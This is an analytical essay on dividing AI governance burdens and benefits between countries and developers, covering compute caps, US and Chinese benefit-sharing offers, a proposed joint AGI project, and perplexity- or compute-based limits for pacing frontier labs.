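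Negotiators could average the three parties' favourite rules, which would give the leader 31.1 units, the challenger 19.9 and everyone else 29.1. But Parson and Zeckhauser think a good rule must be easy to state and hard to change in small steps. They imagine a treaty in which three countries cut emissions in the ratio 1 to 1.32 to 1.73, and predict that all three would keep pushing for slightly better numbers. An average has the same weakness. Still, many climate delegates surveyed by Kesternich and colleagues were willing to mix rules.

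Environmental treaties have mostly used equal percentage cuts. For example, more than 20 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. Parson and Zeckhauser knew of only one recent exception in which countries negotiated each share separately. It was a European directive on power stations and other large plants, and negotiating it took five years of twice-weekly meetings.

Equal percentage cuts preserve countries' existing shares, so past treaties that used them support the leader's position. But Parson and Zeckhauser doubt that unequal countries would accept equal cuts when the stakes are high. A country may tolerate an unfair share of a small burden to reach agreement quickly, but it has much less reason to do so if it believes that compute will determine its wealth and military strength.

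Complete bans are easier to negotiate than partial limits. When a full phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer proved feasible, about ninety governments agreed to it with little difficulty, because zero is the same for everybody and hard to weaken. This helps explain why treaty drafters like a ceiling on training runs. Every country would have the same limit of zero runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, though most countries would give up nothing they now do.

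A cut can work without every country taking part. Parson and Zeckhauser modelled ten countries with emissions like those of the largest polluters of the 1980s. The two largest, corresponding to the United States and the Soviet Union, would cut together even if nobody else did. The third and fourth would join only as a pair, and the tenth would stay out. Similarly, the leader and the challenger in the compute example have 85 of the 100 units and could make the whole cut themselves, as under the 85/15 rule. The comparison is imperfect because the largest countries in the model suffer most from pollution and so have the most reason to cut, while the leaders in AI may also have the most to gain from continuing.

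### What counts as a country's compute

The invented leader resembles the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates on its page *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. If 80 units were divided by those shares, the United States would get 57.6, China 8 and all other countries 14.4. Parity between the United States and China would give each 32.8, about four times what China would get under existing shares. Persuading the United States to accept parity would therefore be even harder than the invented figures suggest.

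These estimates count chips by where they are, but a treaty could count them in other ways.

If chips count towards their owner's country, the United States had more than 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71%, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024, and other American companies own more. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the Chinese share at about 11%, using Epoch AI's ownership data and measuring chips by the power they draw. Measuring by power gives a larger share to countries with less efficient chips.

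The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to a chart by Poleg. If a treaty divided the cap in proportion to past training compute, the rest of the world would get almost nothing, although it has close to a fifth of the AI chips.

Suppose the leader's companies own 10 of the 15 units in other countries. The existing-share rule still gives the parties 56, 12 and 12 if it counts compute by location, but 64, 12 and 4 if it counts by owner. If it uses shares of past training instead, and these are 80%, 19% and 1%, it gives 64, 15.2 and 0.8. The challenger gets the most when the rule uses past training, and the other countries get the most when it counts by location.

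The unit a party prefers also depends on the rule for dividing the limit. Under existing shares, the leader wants its companies' foreign data centres to count as its own, because that gives it a larger claim. Under equal shares per head, its quota is 3.2 units however those data centres are counted, so it would rather they count against another country's quota. A good test of a government's consistency is therefore whether it keeps its preferred unit when the rule changes.

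Who uses the chips can matter as much as who owns them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use, and the database attributes it to the cloud companies that rent it to them. The chips that Chinese companies have rented in Southeast Asia would count as Malaysian or Thai by location and often as American by owner.

The ownership data also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Counting them would raise China's claim under the existing-share rule by about half and reward the smuggling, but leaving them out would give China a reason to keep them hidden, which would undermine the treaty's main purpose.

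The date on which compute is counted also matters. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a 20% cut would undo only about ten weeks of growth. A treaty that took a year to negotiate would therefore need a baseline date well before it was signed, or countries would rush to buy chips to enlarge their claims. China could ask for a date before the American export controls began, and the United States could reply that most of the compute being divided did not exist then.

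Similar disputes arose over the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for limits below what countries already have. American negotiators said the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu* was unfinished and wanted Japan to scrap it. Japan insisted it was finished and kept it. In return, the United States and Britain got additional new ships.

### Whether a cap would freeze the leader's advantage

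A challenger can object that any cap near existing shares turns a temporary lead into a legal right. In the example, the leader has almost five times the challenger's compute both before and after the cut, but before the treaty the challenger was free to try to catch up.

Americans can make the opposite complaint. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their draft treaty. Both complaints have some merit, because the draft treats chips and new models differently. The United States would keep its chips and could still run its existing models, but it could not use its larger data centres to train better ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The treaty would therefore preserve a very large American lead in the chips to run existing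 models and, by that estimate, a small lead in the models themselves.

The main reply to the challenger is that a race without a cap could leave it even further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A country that expects its share to shrink should welcome a treaty that fixes that share at today's level.

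But that forecast compares two companies, and China can also import, rent or smuggle chips. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's compute will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. If so, a cap at present shares would leave China with a share about a quarter smaller than it could otherwise expect. The reply is also awkward when the United States makes it, because American export controls are a large part of what holds Huawei back. It amounts to telling China to accept a smaller share now because the United States will otherwise widen the gap.

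Disagreement about the future could block a deal even if both sides accepted the same rule. Suppose the leader expects an uncapped race to end with 80% of compute for itself and 5% for the challenger, while the challenger expects 60% for the leader and 30% for itself. Both would refuse to fix the shares at 70% and 15%, because each expects to do better without a deal, though they cannot both be right. The plaintiffs and defendants in the accident experiments failed to settle for much the same reason. Unlike a dispute about fairness, this disagreement has a factual answer, but nobody will know it until the race is over.

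A treaty could reduce the objection by changing the shares over time. For example, it could start with existing shares and move the two leading powers halfway to parity over ten years, which would give the leader 45 units and the challenger 23. The leader would have to believe that it would still be safe at the end, and the challenger would have to believe that the leader would not withdraw shortly before then. None of the three treaty proposals includes such a schedule, although Scher and colleagues think the restrictions may have to last for decades.

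The naval treaty limited Japan to 60% of the tonnage that the United States and Britain were each allowed in the largest warships, when Japan had wanted 70%. By 1934 Japan was demanding equality, and that December it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

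## Sharing the benefits of AI: rival offers from governments and firms

A treaty on compute would make the leading countries give up something their rivals had bargained for. But when governments and companies offer to share the benefits of AI, they usually choose what to give. Their choice is evidence about their motives, because some gifts require a large sacrifice and others bring the giver customers.

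### Three things to share

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money, such as part of a company's profits. The table splits the first two forms because how much the giver gives up varies within them.

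| What the giver shares | What it costs the giver | What the giver may gain | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips it could have used itself, and perhaps a new competitor | Sales, if it charges for them | Hardly, once they have shipped |
| Training and know-how | Little money, some lost advantage | Engineers used to its tools | No |
| Use of models on its own servers | Running costs, some misuse | Customers and influence | At any time |
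| Models anyone can download | Fees, and control over misuse | Wide adoption | No |
| Money | The full amount | Goodwill | Only future payments |

Dennis and colleagues also describe three motives for sharing. Some people want AI to speed up growth in poorer countries, and some want those countries to develop AI themselves instead of depending on foreign systems. Leading states may share for geopolitical reasons, such as winning allies, keeping a rival out of a market or persuading others to accept safety rules.

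Each motive favours a different form of sharing. A country that wants its own AI industry needs chips and know-how, which are the riskiest things to share because they could help someone build a dangerous system. Money is the most flexible gift, but a country that receives only money still relies on foreign AI. Access to AI is the easiest to arrange, partly because companies want to sell it anyway. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis point out that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times and that prices for advanced models are falling fast. An offer of access may therefore add little to what the market would provide.

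### American packages and Chinese training places

The United States mainly offers to sell access to its AI. Under a 2025 executive order, the Commerce Department promotes complete packages of American AI, from chips and data systems to models, security and applications. American diplomats present these packages to foreign buyers, and the sellers may get faster export licensing and referrals for federal finance. Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department chose the first 33 in November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which American officials now use in place of "AI".

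In a press release from the International Trade Administration, a senior official described the buyers as "trusted partners around the world". CyberScoop quotes the executive order's blunter aim, to "secure our continued technological dominance". The implied rule is that countries get American AI if Washington trusts them and they can pay.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the detailed terms. Officials presume that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, is American. Americans must normally own most of any company whose model is in the package, though the terms are looser for open models. No company from a "country of concern", such as China, may take part, even as a local subcontractor.

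A proposal also has a stronger case if buyers in its target market are choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A poor country that China is courting is therefore more likely to get American attention than an equally poor one that China ignores.

One exception lets a foreign company supply the hardware or models for a package in its own country if the Commerce Secretary decides that this serves the American national interest. American companies then lose what are probably the most valuable parts of the sale. Selling the rest may still be better than losing the whole contract to a Chinese supplier, so the exception can be read as either generosity or good business.

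Chips can also go abroad under separate deals. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal that would allow up to 300,000 advanced chips to go to Qatar by the end of 2028. Qatar's national AI company could have up to 100,000 of them, and American companies could put the other 200,000 in data centres they run there. The department openly justifies the deal by its gains for the United States, such as higher exports. The deal is hard to count as benefit-sharing, since Qatar is rich and no one has announced a discount.

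China's main offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, including China, founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Its members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon. They committed to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit" in the founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi Jinping called the organisation an answer to the Global South. The implied rule is that every country has an equal right to take part and that poorer countries deserve help.

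China's help is small so far. At the launch conference, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the 130 or so developing countries in the G77 shared them equally, each would get seven or eight a year. Training is the cheapest resource to share, and trainees may go home preferring Chinese tools.

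But self-interest is not the only explanation for the choice. China is short of advanced chips, so it could hardly export many even if it wanted to. Training places also have an advantage for the recipient, because nobody can take back what an engineer has learned. The same is true of the open models that Chinese developers give away.

### What developing countries ask for at the United Nations

Countries with little AI of their own have mostly taken their case to the United Nations, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make binding decisions. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mainly poorer ones, belonged to none of the seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Their governments want the means to build AI and a say in the rules that govern it.

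At the Shanghai launch of an intergovernmental organization for AI cooperation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He has also called for a voluntary $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries.

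A $3 billion fund is modest beside the Qatar deal. The Commerce Department values Qatar's 300,000 chips at "tens of billions of dollars", which means at least $20 billion, or about $67,000 each. At that price, $3 billion would buy at most 45,000 chips, fewer than half the number Qatar's national company may import.

Sharing by need gives these governments the most and costs them nothing. The best argument for it is that an extra dollar helps poor people more than rich people.

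The form of the request does not quite fit simple self-interest either. A government that wanted the most benefit for its budget would ask for cash, which it could spend on anything. Requests for skills and computing power suggest that many governments do want to build AI themselves. A more cynical reading is that ministers prefer national data centres, which they can open publicly, to cheap access to a foreign model on farmers' phones. The interests of a government and its citizens can differ, and speeches about fairness between countries rarely address that difference.

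Larger powers also use the language of development for their own purposes. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, with American support, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The resolution called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and China criticizes American export controls in almost the same terms.

Washington has since become less willing to discuss the matter at the UN. In September 2025 White House official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The American lead counts for less at the UN than in any other forum, because each country has one vote in the General Assembly.

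### What companies promise

AI companies describe sharing the benefits of AI as part of their purpose. Dennis and colleagues note that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's 2018 charter. The companies' offers differ mainly in when they cost the company anything.

National partnerships cost a company little. In 2025 OpenAI launched a programme to help countries build data centres and to adapt ChatGPT to local needs. It said partner countries would also invest in its own data centre project, which began in the United States. This is access sharing, and the company gains customers and capital from it. The programme may still help partner countries, as a normal sale helps the buyer.

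From 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. This resembled the contribution rule for burdens, applied to gains, because those who paid for the work got a very large but finite reward and everyone else had a claim to the rest. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The non-profit received about 26% of them, plus a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

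Which arrangement is more generous depends on how well the company does. Suppose all the caps together had come to $2 trillion, and ignore the right to extra shares:

| Final value of the company | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | $700 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

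The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if OpenAI is merely one of the world's most valuable companies, but the old one was better if AI transforms the economy, the case the cap was meant to cover. Investors had pressed for the change while the company's value was rising fast. Both sides could call the result fair, since the non-profit swapped an uncertain claim for one that already has a market value.

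Another proposal, the "windfall clause" that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues designed in 2020, ties the threshold to the size of the world economy. A company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output. Their example schedule takes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of the next slice. If world output is $120 trillion, a company earning $200 billion a year would owe $0.8 billion, and one earning $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion.

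OpenAI has also suggested a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth from AI. Such a fund would share the benefits equally per person, but only within one country, so someone in Kenya would get nothing from an American fund.

Anthropic's co-founders fit the pattern of cheap promises least well. They have pledged to give away 80% of their personal wealth, which will cost them billions of dollars even if AI turns out to be an ordinary industry. The pledge doesn't commit the company's other shareholders, however, and it gives poorer countries no enforceable claim because the founders will choose who benefits.

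### Shares in a joint AI project

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, sets out the most detailed plan for dividing the gains in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the best people at nearly all economically useful mental work. Intelsat was an international body that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. The United States set it up in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

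Members of Intelsat had votes in proportion to their expected use of the satellites, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% of the votes. The estimate also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so a rule that sounds neutral gave the United States a larger share because of places like Hawaii and Guam.

Important decisions needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans could not pass those decisions without some European support. The agreement was provisional, and the permanent one that replaced it in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

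The 2025 paper gives no shares for AI, but Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes some, in a plan its author presents as a rough best guess. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban large training runs outside the joint project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

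Other countries would be "in good standing" if they stopped training frontier models. They would share a tenth of the equity, half of it split equally between countries and half by population. The rest of the equity would be for sale. To see what the plan means for ordinary people, suppose that the project makes a profit of $1 trillion a year and pays it all out:

| | Share of world population | Share of equity | Profit per person |
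|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 52% | about $1,500 |
| Eight other founders together | 5% | 15% | about $360 |
| Everyone else, if all are in good standing | 91% | 10% | about $13 |
| For sale to countries, companies and people | | 23% | goes to the buyers |

India would get about 1% of the equity for about 18% of the world's people, or some $7 a head. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would get about $27,000 a head, because half of the reserved tenth is divided equally among countries regardless of size. Most of the inequality in the table comes from shares the founders would pay for, investing in proportion to their holdings, while countries in good standing would get theirs free. If buyers took up everything for sale, the Americans would put up about 58% of the money and receive 52% of the profits. The founders' gain at everybody else's expense is the right to buy most of what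 might be the best investment in history.

The American majority would settle ordinary decisions. Major ones, such as releasing a model or setting limits on its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block a major decision, even the four smallest. The plan also includes switches that any founder could use to shut down the data centres, to stop the Americans from taking over.

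The author admits that this membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries any say, since the United States would otherwise probably develop AGI without them. Forethought adds that foreign influence over a few decisions may bring most of the benefit of a fully shared project. China would not be a founder, because the Americans would presumably refuse, but it could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder either, to make it easier for China to join.

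The plan is unusual because its author has no obvious stake in an American majority and does not call the division fair. But feasibility is a weak guide to the right number. If the alternative is an American monopoly, other countries would do better to accept 40% of the equity, or 30%, than to refuse it, so the argument supports an American share of 52% no more than one of 45% or 65%. It also depends on a guess about the smallest share Washington would accept, and Washington has an incentive to make that guess as high as possible.

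The satellite precedent also gives only limited reassurance about renegotiation. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the other members could wait for better terms. Forethought's draft treaty also provides for a new agreement, within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the American lead might have grown, which Forethought acknowledges could make the United States less willing to give up influence.

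### When sharing serves both sides

Intelsat is nonetheless good evidence that self-interested sharing can help the recipients. In 1960 the American telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellites. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. Its medium-altitude satellites also required expensive ground stations. The American government was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in those countries, and it preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth and need simpler ground stations. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969, and it probably served poor countries sooner than AT&T would have.

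Dennis and colleagues see similar possibilities in AI. A leading country could offer access on condition that others adopt safety standards, which would protect both sides. Sharing could also make a race less dangerous. Suppose a developer can raise its chance of winning from 40% to 50% by skipping safety tests. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, skipping the tests is worth 10 to the developer on average. If the winner must give the loser 30, skipping them is worth only 4, because the gap between winning and losing falls from 100 to 40. The incentive to skip tests shrinks only if the developer believes the winner will pay.

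Governments and firms that share technology for their own benefit tend to stop when they no longer benefit. Intelsat's rules required it to charge rich and poor countries the same prices, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor ones paid less too. But rich countries gradually lost interest in supporting Intelsat. After the Cold War, the United States had less need to win over developing countries with satellites, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

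### Whether sharing buys dependence

A country that builds its hospitals and tax offices around foreign AI may later find it hard to refuse the supplier's government. Suppose a subsidised package saves a country $50 million but would cost $200 million to replace. Once the package is in place, the supplier could demand concessions worth up to $200 million before the country would be better off leaving. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of coercion among the main problems with benefit-sharing. They add that a leading state with geopolitical motives may see the dependence as an advantage.

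The American packages seem likely to make buyers somewhat dependent, since they cover everything from chips to applications and exclude Chinese models and partners. Washington has also changed its chip export rules several times since 2022, so buyers have reason to worry about future supplies. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) have the opposite concern. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, they argue that officials should treat the programme as a tool of foreign policy and not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If their worry is justified, the programme gives foreign buyers little that is new and Washington little influence.

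Recipients can limit how much they depend on a supplier. They keep downloaded models and trained engineers when a supplier leaves, but they can lose access to a model on a foreign server within minutes. Having two possible suppliers also helps. The American rule that favours contested markets rewards countries for keeping a Chinese offer open. Indonesia and Brazil can belong to China's new organisation and still buy American chips, though they now need a licence for the best ones. Keeping two possible suppliers works better for large countries than for small ones that neither side is trying to win over.

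Anyone who raises this objection also has to compare dependence with the alternative. Hardly any country can build the whole chain of AI technology alone, and a poor country that refused all foreign AI to stay independent would have slower growth and worse services. A government might sensibly accept dependence for translation software but refuse it for the police or the electricity grid.

### Different duties for different countries

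Poor countries also have an interest in what any AI rules would require of them. Supporters of "common but differentiated" duties, a phrase from the 1992 climate convention, want all countries to accept some rules, while the leading AI countries accept stricter ones and help the others pay to comply. The leading countries create most of the risk, earn most of the profits and have nearly all the specialists. A government with a handful of AI experts cannot run a safety institute, and the money it would spend trying might save more lives in clinics.

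The most practical reply is that a list of countries like the one in the climate convention could give lighter duties to China, one of the two leading AI powers, because it calls itself a developing country. China said in September 2025 that it would no longer seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, but it kept its developing status. Negotiators can avoid the problem by attaching duties to activities rather than to countries. Under Forethought's draft treaty, for example, any member needs permission for a training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations. In practice, this rule concerns only a few countries, and would cover China if China joined.

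A second reply is that a model's danger does not depend on the wealth of the country where it was trained. If poor countries had weaker rules, developers could move their riskiest work there, and everyone would be exposed to the result. Supporters of differentiated duties can answer that few poor countries have the electricity or chips for such work. That is true today, but the large data centres going up in the Gulf show how quickly a country with money and power plants can become a possible host.

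Lighter duties can also harm the people they are meant to help. If a poor country does not require tests of medical chatbots, its patients get untested ones. This objection applies to rules that protect local users, but hardly at all to who pays for the tests.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, offers a way to separate the duty to comply from the cost of complying. It gave developing countries ten more years to phase out the harmful chemicals, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund that covered the extra cost. Every country ended up with the same obligation. An AI agreement could copy this by requiring the same tests everywhere and charging most of the cost to the countries with frontier developers. The ozone negotiators had an easier job, however, because they could estimate what it cost a factory to switch to another chemical. Nobody knows yet what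 it costs to make an advanced AI system safe, so donors and recipients could each choose the estimate they preferred.

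## Who should slow down: safety burdens between AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models increasingly agree that the industry should be able to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. But the request for tools doesn't settle which company would have to stop first.

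### Two companies and one measure

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree together to limit the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei expected a coordinated slowdown to give time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic therefore offered to bear what is probably the lighter burden by itself, and the heavier one only if its rivals did too.

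On 22 November, OpenAI offered a possible measure for the second step. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's internal scores for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

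Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes a threshold. The rules would be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a proposal has to start somewhere, but a limit without a number does not yet restrict OpenAI.

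Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI gave Anthropic, its main rival, useful information. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. American and Chinese officials have not exchanged comparable information about chips.

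### How perplexity works

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Perplexity measures only the result of the first stage.

Suppose the test text is three words long, and the model gave the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the same as if the model had given each word a probability of 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that typical probability, so here it is 4, and the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers often report the *loss* instead, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, or 1.39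 for the first model and 0.92 for the second.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has held up while many other tests have become obsolete. It is hard to compare between companies, though, because each developer's models split text into pieces, called tokens, differently. If a third model splits the same three words into six tokens and also gives the whole text a probability of 1/64, its perplexity is 2. It looks twice as good as the first model, although both predict the text equally well. Using a shared test text and measuring per letter instead of per token would fix this, but the published curves come from each company's own code, so outsiders can compare only their slopes.

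### What a limit on perplexity would miss

The first drawback of perplexity that Kaplan names is that it misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures he used. The capability score combines many benchmarks. A lower loss means better prediction.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
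| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, they could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and score. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the best scores (the plausible range is 35% to 75%). On that evidence, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. If perplexity were capped, those companies would put more effort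 into everything else.

His second drawback is that a developer can change the number by changing how it trains or tests a model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. If a Z appears in the test text, the model has given a probability of zero to something that happened. This makes the product zero and the perplexity infinite, which is the worst possible score. An auditor would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and it may be unclear what counts as cheating if a company has an honest reason to change its training method.

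The third is that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they could not yet use, a related problem that Larsen and colleagues call overhang. If the cap were lifted or somebody broke it, all these improvements would arrive at once.

These objections hold up well technically, and people with no model to sell made most of the same points. Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz (2026) had written in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity misses at least half the picture. Pachocki had conceded the gap himself and wanted other measurements used alongside perplexity. The two companies therefore disagree less about the facts than about how much a limit should rest on perplexity. Larsen and colleagues agree with the objections but would still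 adopt the cap if a reasonable third party administered it, because they think an imperfect standard that companies can amend is better than none.

### Which developer each measure would stop first

Public figures don't show whether a perplexity limit would stop OpenAI or Anthropic first. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's curve as showing that its pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal up to GPT-6.2, with an internal model even further ahead. If so, a limit at the level of GPT-6.2 would stop that internal model. Anthropic reports its losses on a different scale, so its curve doesn't show whether it has a model equally close to the limit. When Mowshowitz wrote, he was still calling on Google to publish anything.

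A limit on compute would stop the heaviest user, but developers rarely disclose how much they use. Which developer it would stop also depends on how compute is counted, as it does for caps divided between countries. A limit on the chips a company owns would restrict Google, which designs and owns its chips, but not OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs. A limit on each training run would instead favour the most efficient developer. If one company needs 30 units of compute to train a model that another can train with 10, a limit of 20 stops only the first.

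There is also a dispute about which compute should count. Serving customers uses a lot of chips without improving the next model, and a slowdown should protect safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting only the compute that goes into improving capabilities. A company under such a limit would have a reason to relabel its work as safety, so they would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, accepting that this will restrict some harmless research. A firm that does a lot of safety work would lose the most from a strict definition and could complain with some justification.

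Benchmark scores capture what a finished model can do, which makes them look like the fairest measure, but they depend on who writes the tests. The capability scores above use a method Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into one number. According to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built its own version from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Competitors could hardly accept a limit based on scores that only Anthropic can calculate.

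Public tests become less useful as models improve. MMLU, for example, is a widely used exam of general knowledge. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score much above 93% is impossible. Once every developer's models score near the maximum, a cap on scores no longer restrains anyone. Public scores also cover only released models, so a limit based on them would restrain whoever releases first but not a company that kept a stronger model for its own researchers.

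Revenue has little to do with capability, which is presumably why nobody in this exchange suggested basing a limit on it. A revenue-based limit would single out Google, whose parent company took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. Counting only AI revenue would be more sensible, but Google does not report it in a form that can be compared with the revenue of a company that sells only AI. Revenue does matter in deciding which companies must obey a safety law.

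### A common ceiling or a common delay

The kind of limit may matter more than the measure. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If both must stop at the leader's present level for a year, the follower catches up after six months, so the ceiling burdens whichever developer is ahead. If both must instead wait two months before each new step, they lose the same amount of time and the six-month gap remains, so the delay works like the existing-share rule.

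OpenAI has proposed ceilings. Anthropic's newest proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), includes both general pacing and a speed limit, which would require a company to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. In September, Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was then winning the race it wanted to slow. If he was right, a common delay would suit Anthropic and a common ceiling would suit its rivals.

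This doesn't establish anybody's motive, and the companies' positions match their interests only loosely. OpenAI's own curve suggests that it would soon run into a ceiling. A delay would most hurt whichever company gets the most help from its own models, which may well be the leader. Counting reinforcement learning, as Kaplan wants, would also close a loophole that Anthropic has used, judging by the three Sonnet models.

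Amodei concedes part of Karpf's point. He writes that a company does more to move the rest of the industry towards safer practice when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds everybody up. The first claim is an argument for Anthropic to stay ahead, but any other company that thought itself the most careful could make the same argument.

### What each company says it has given up

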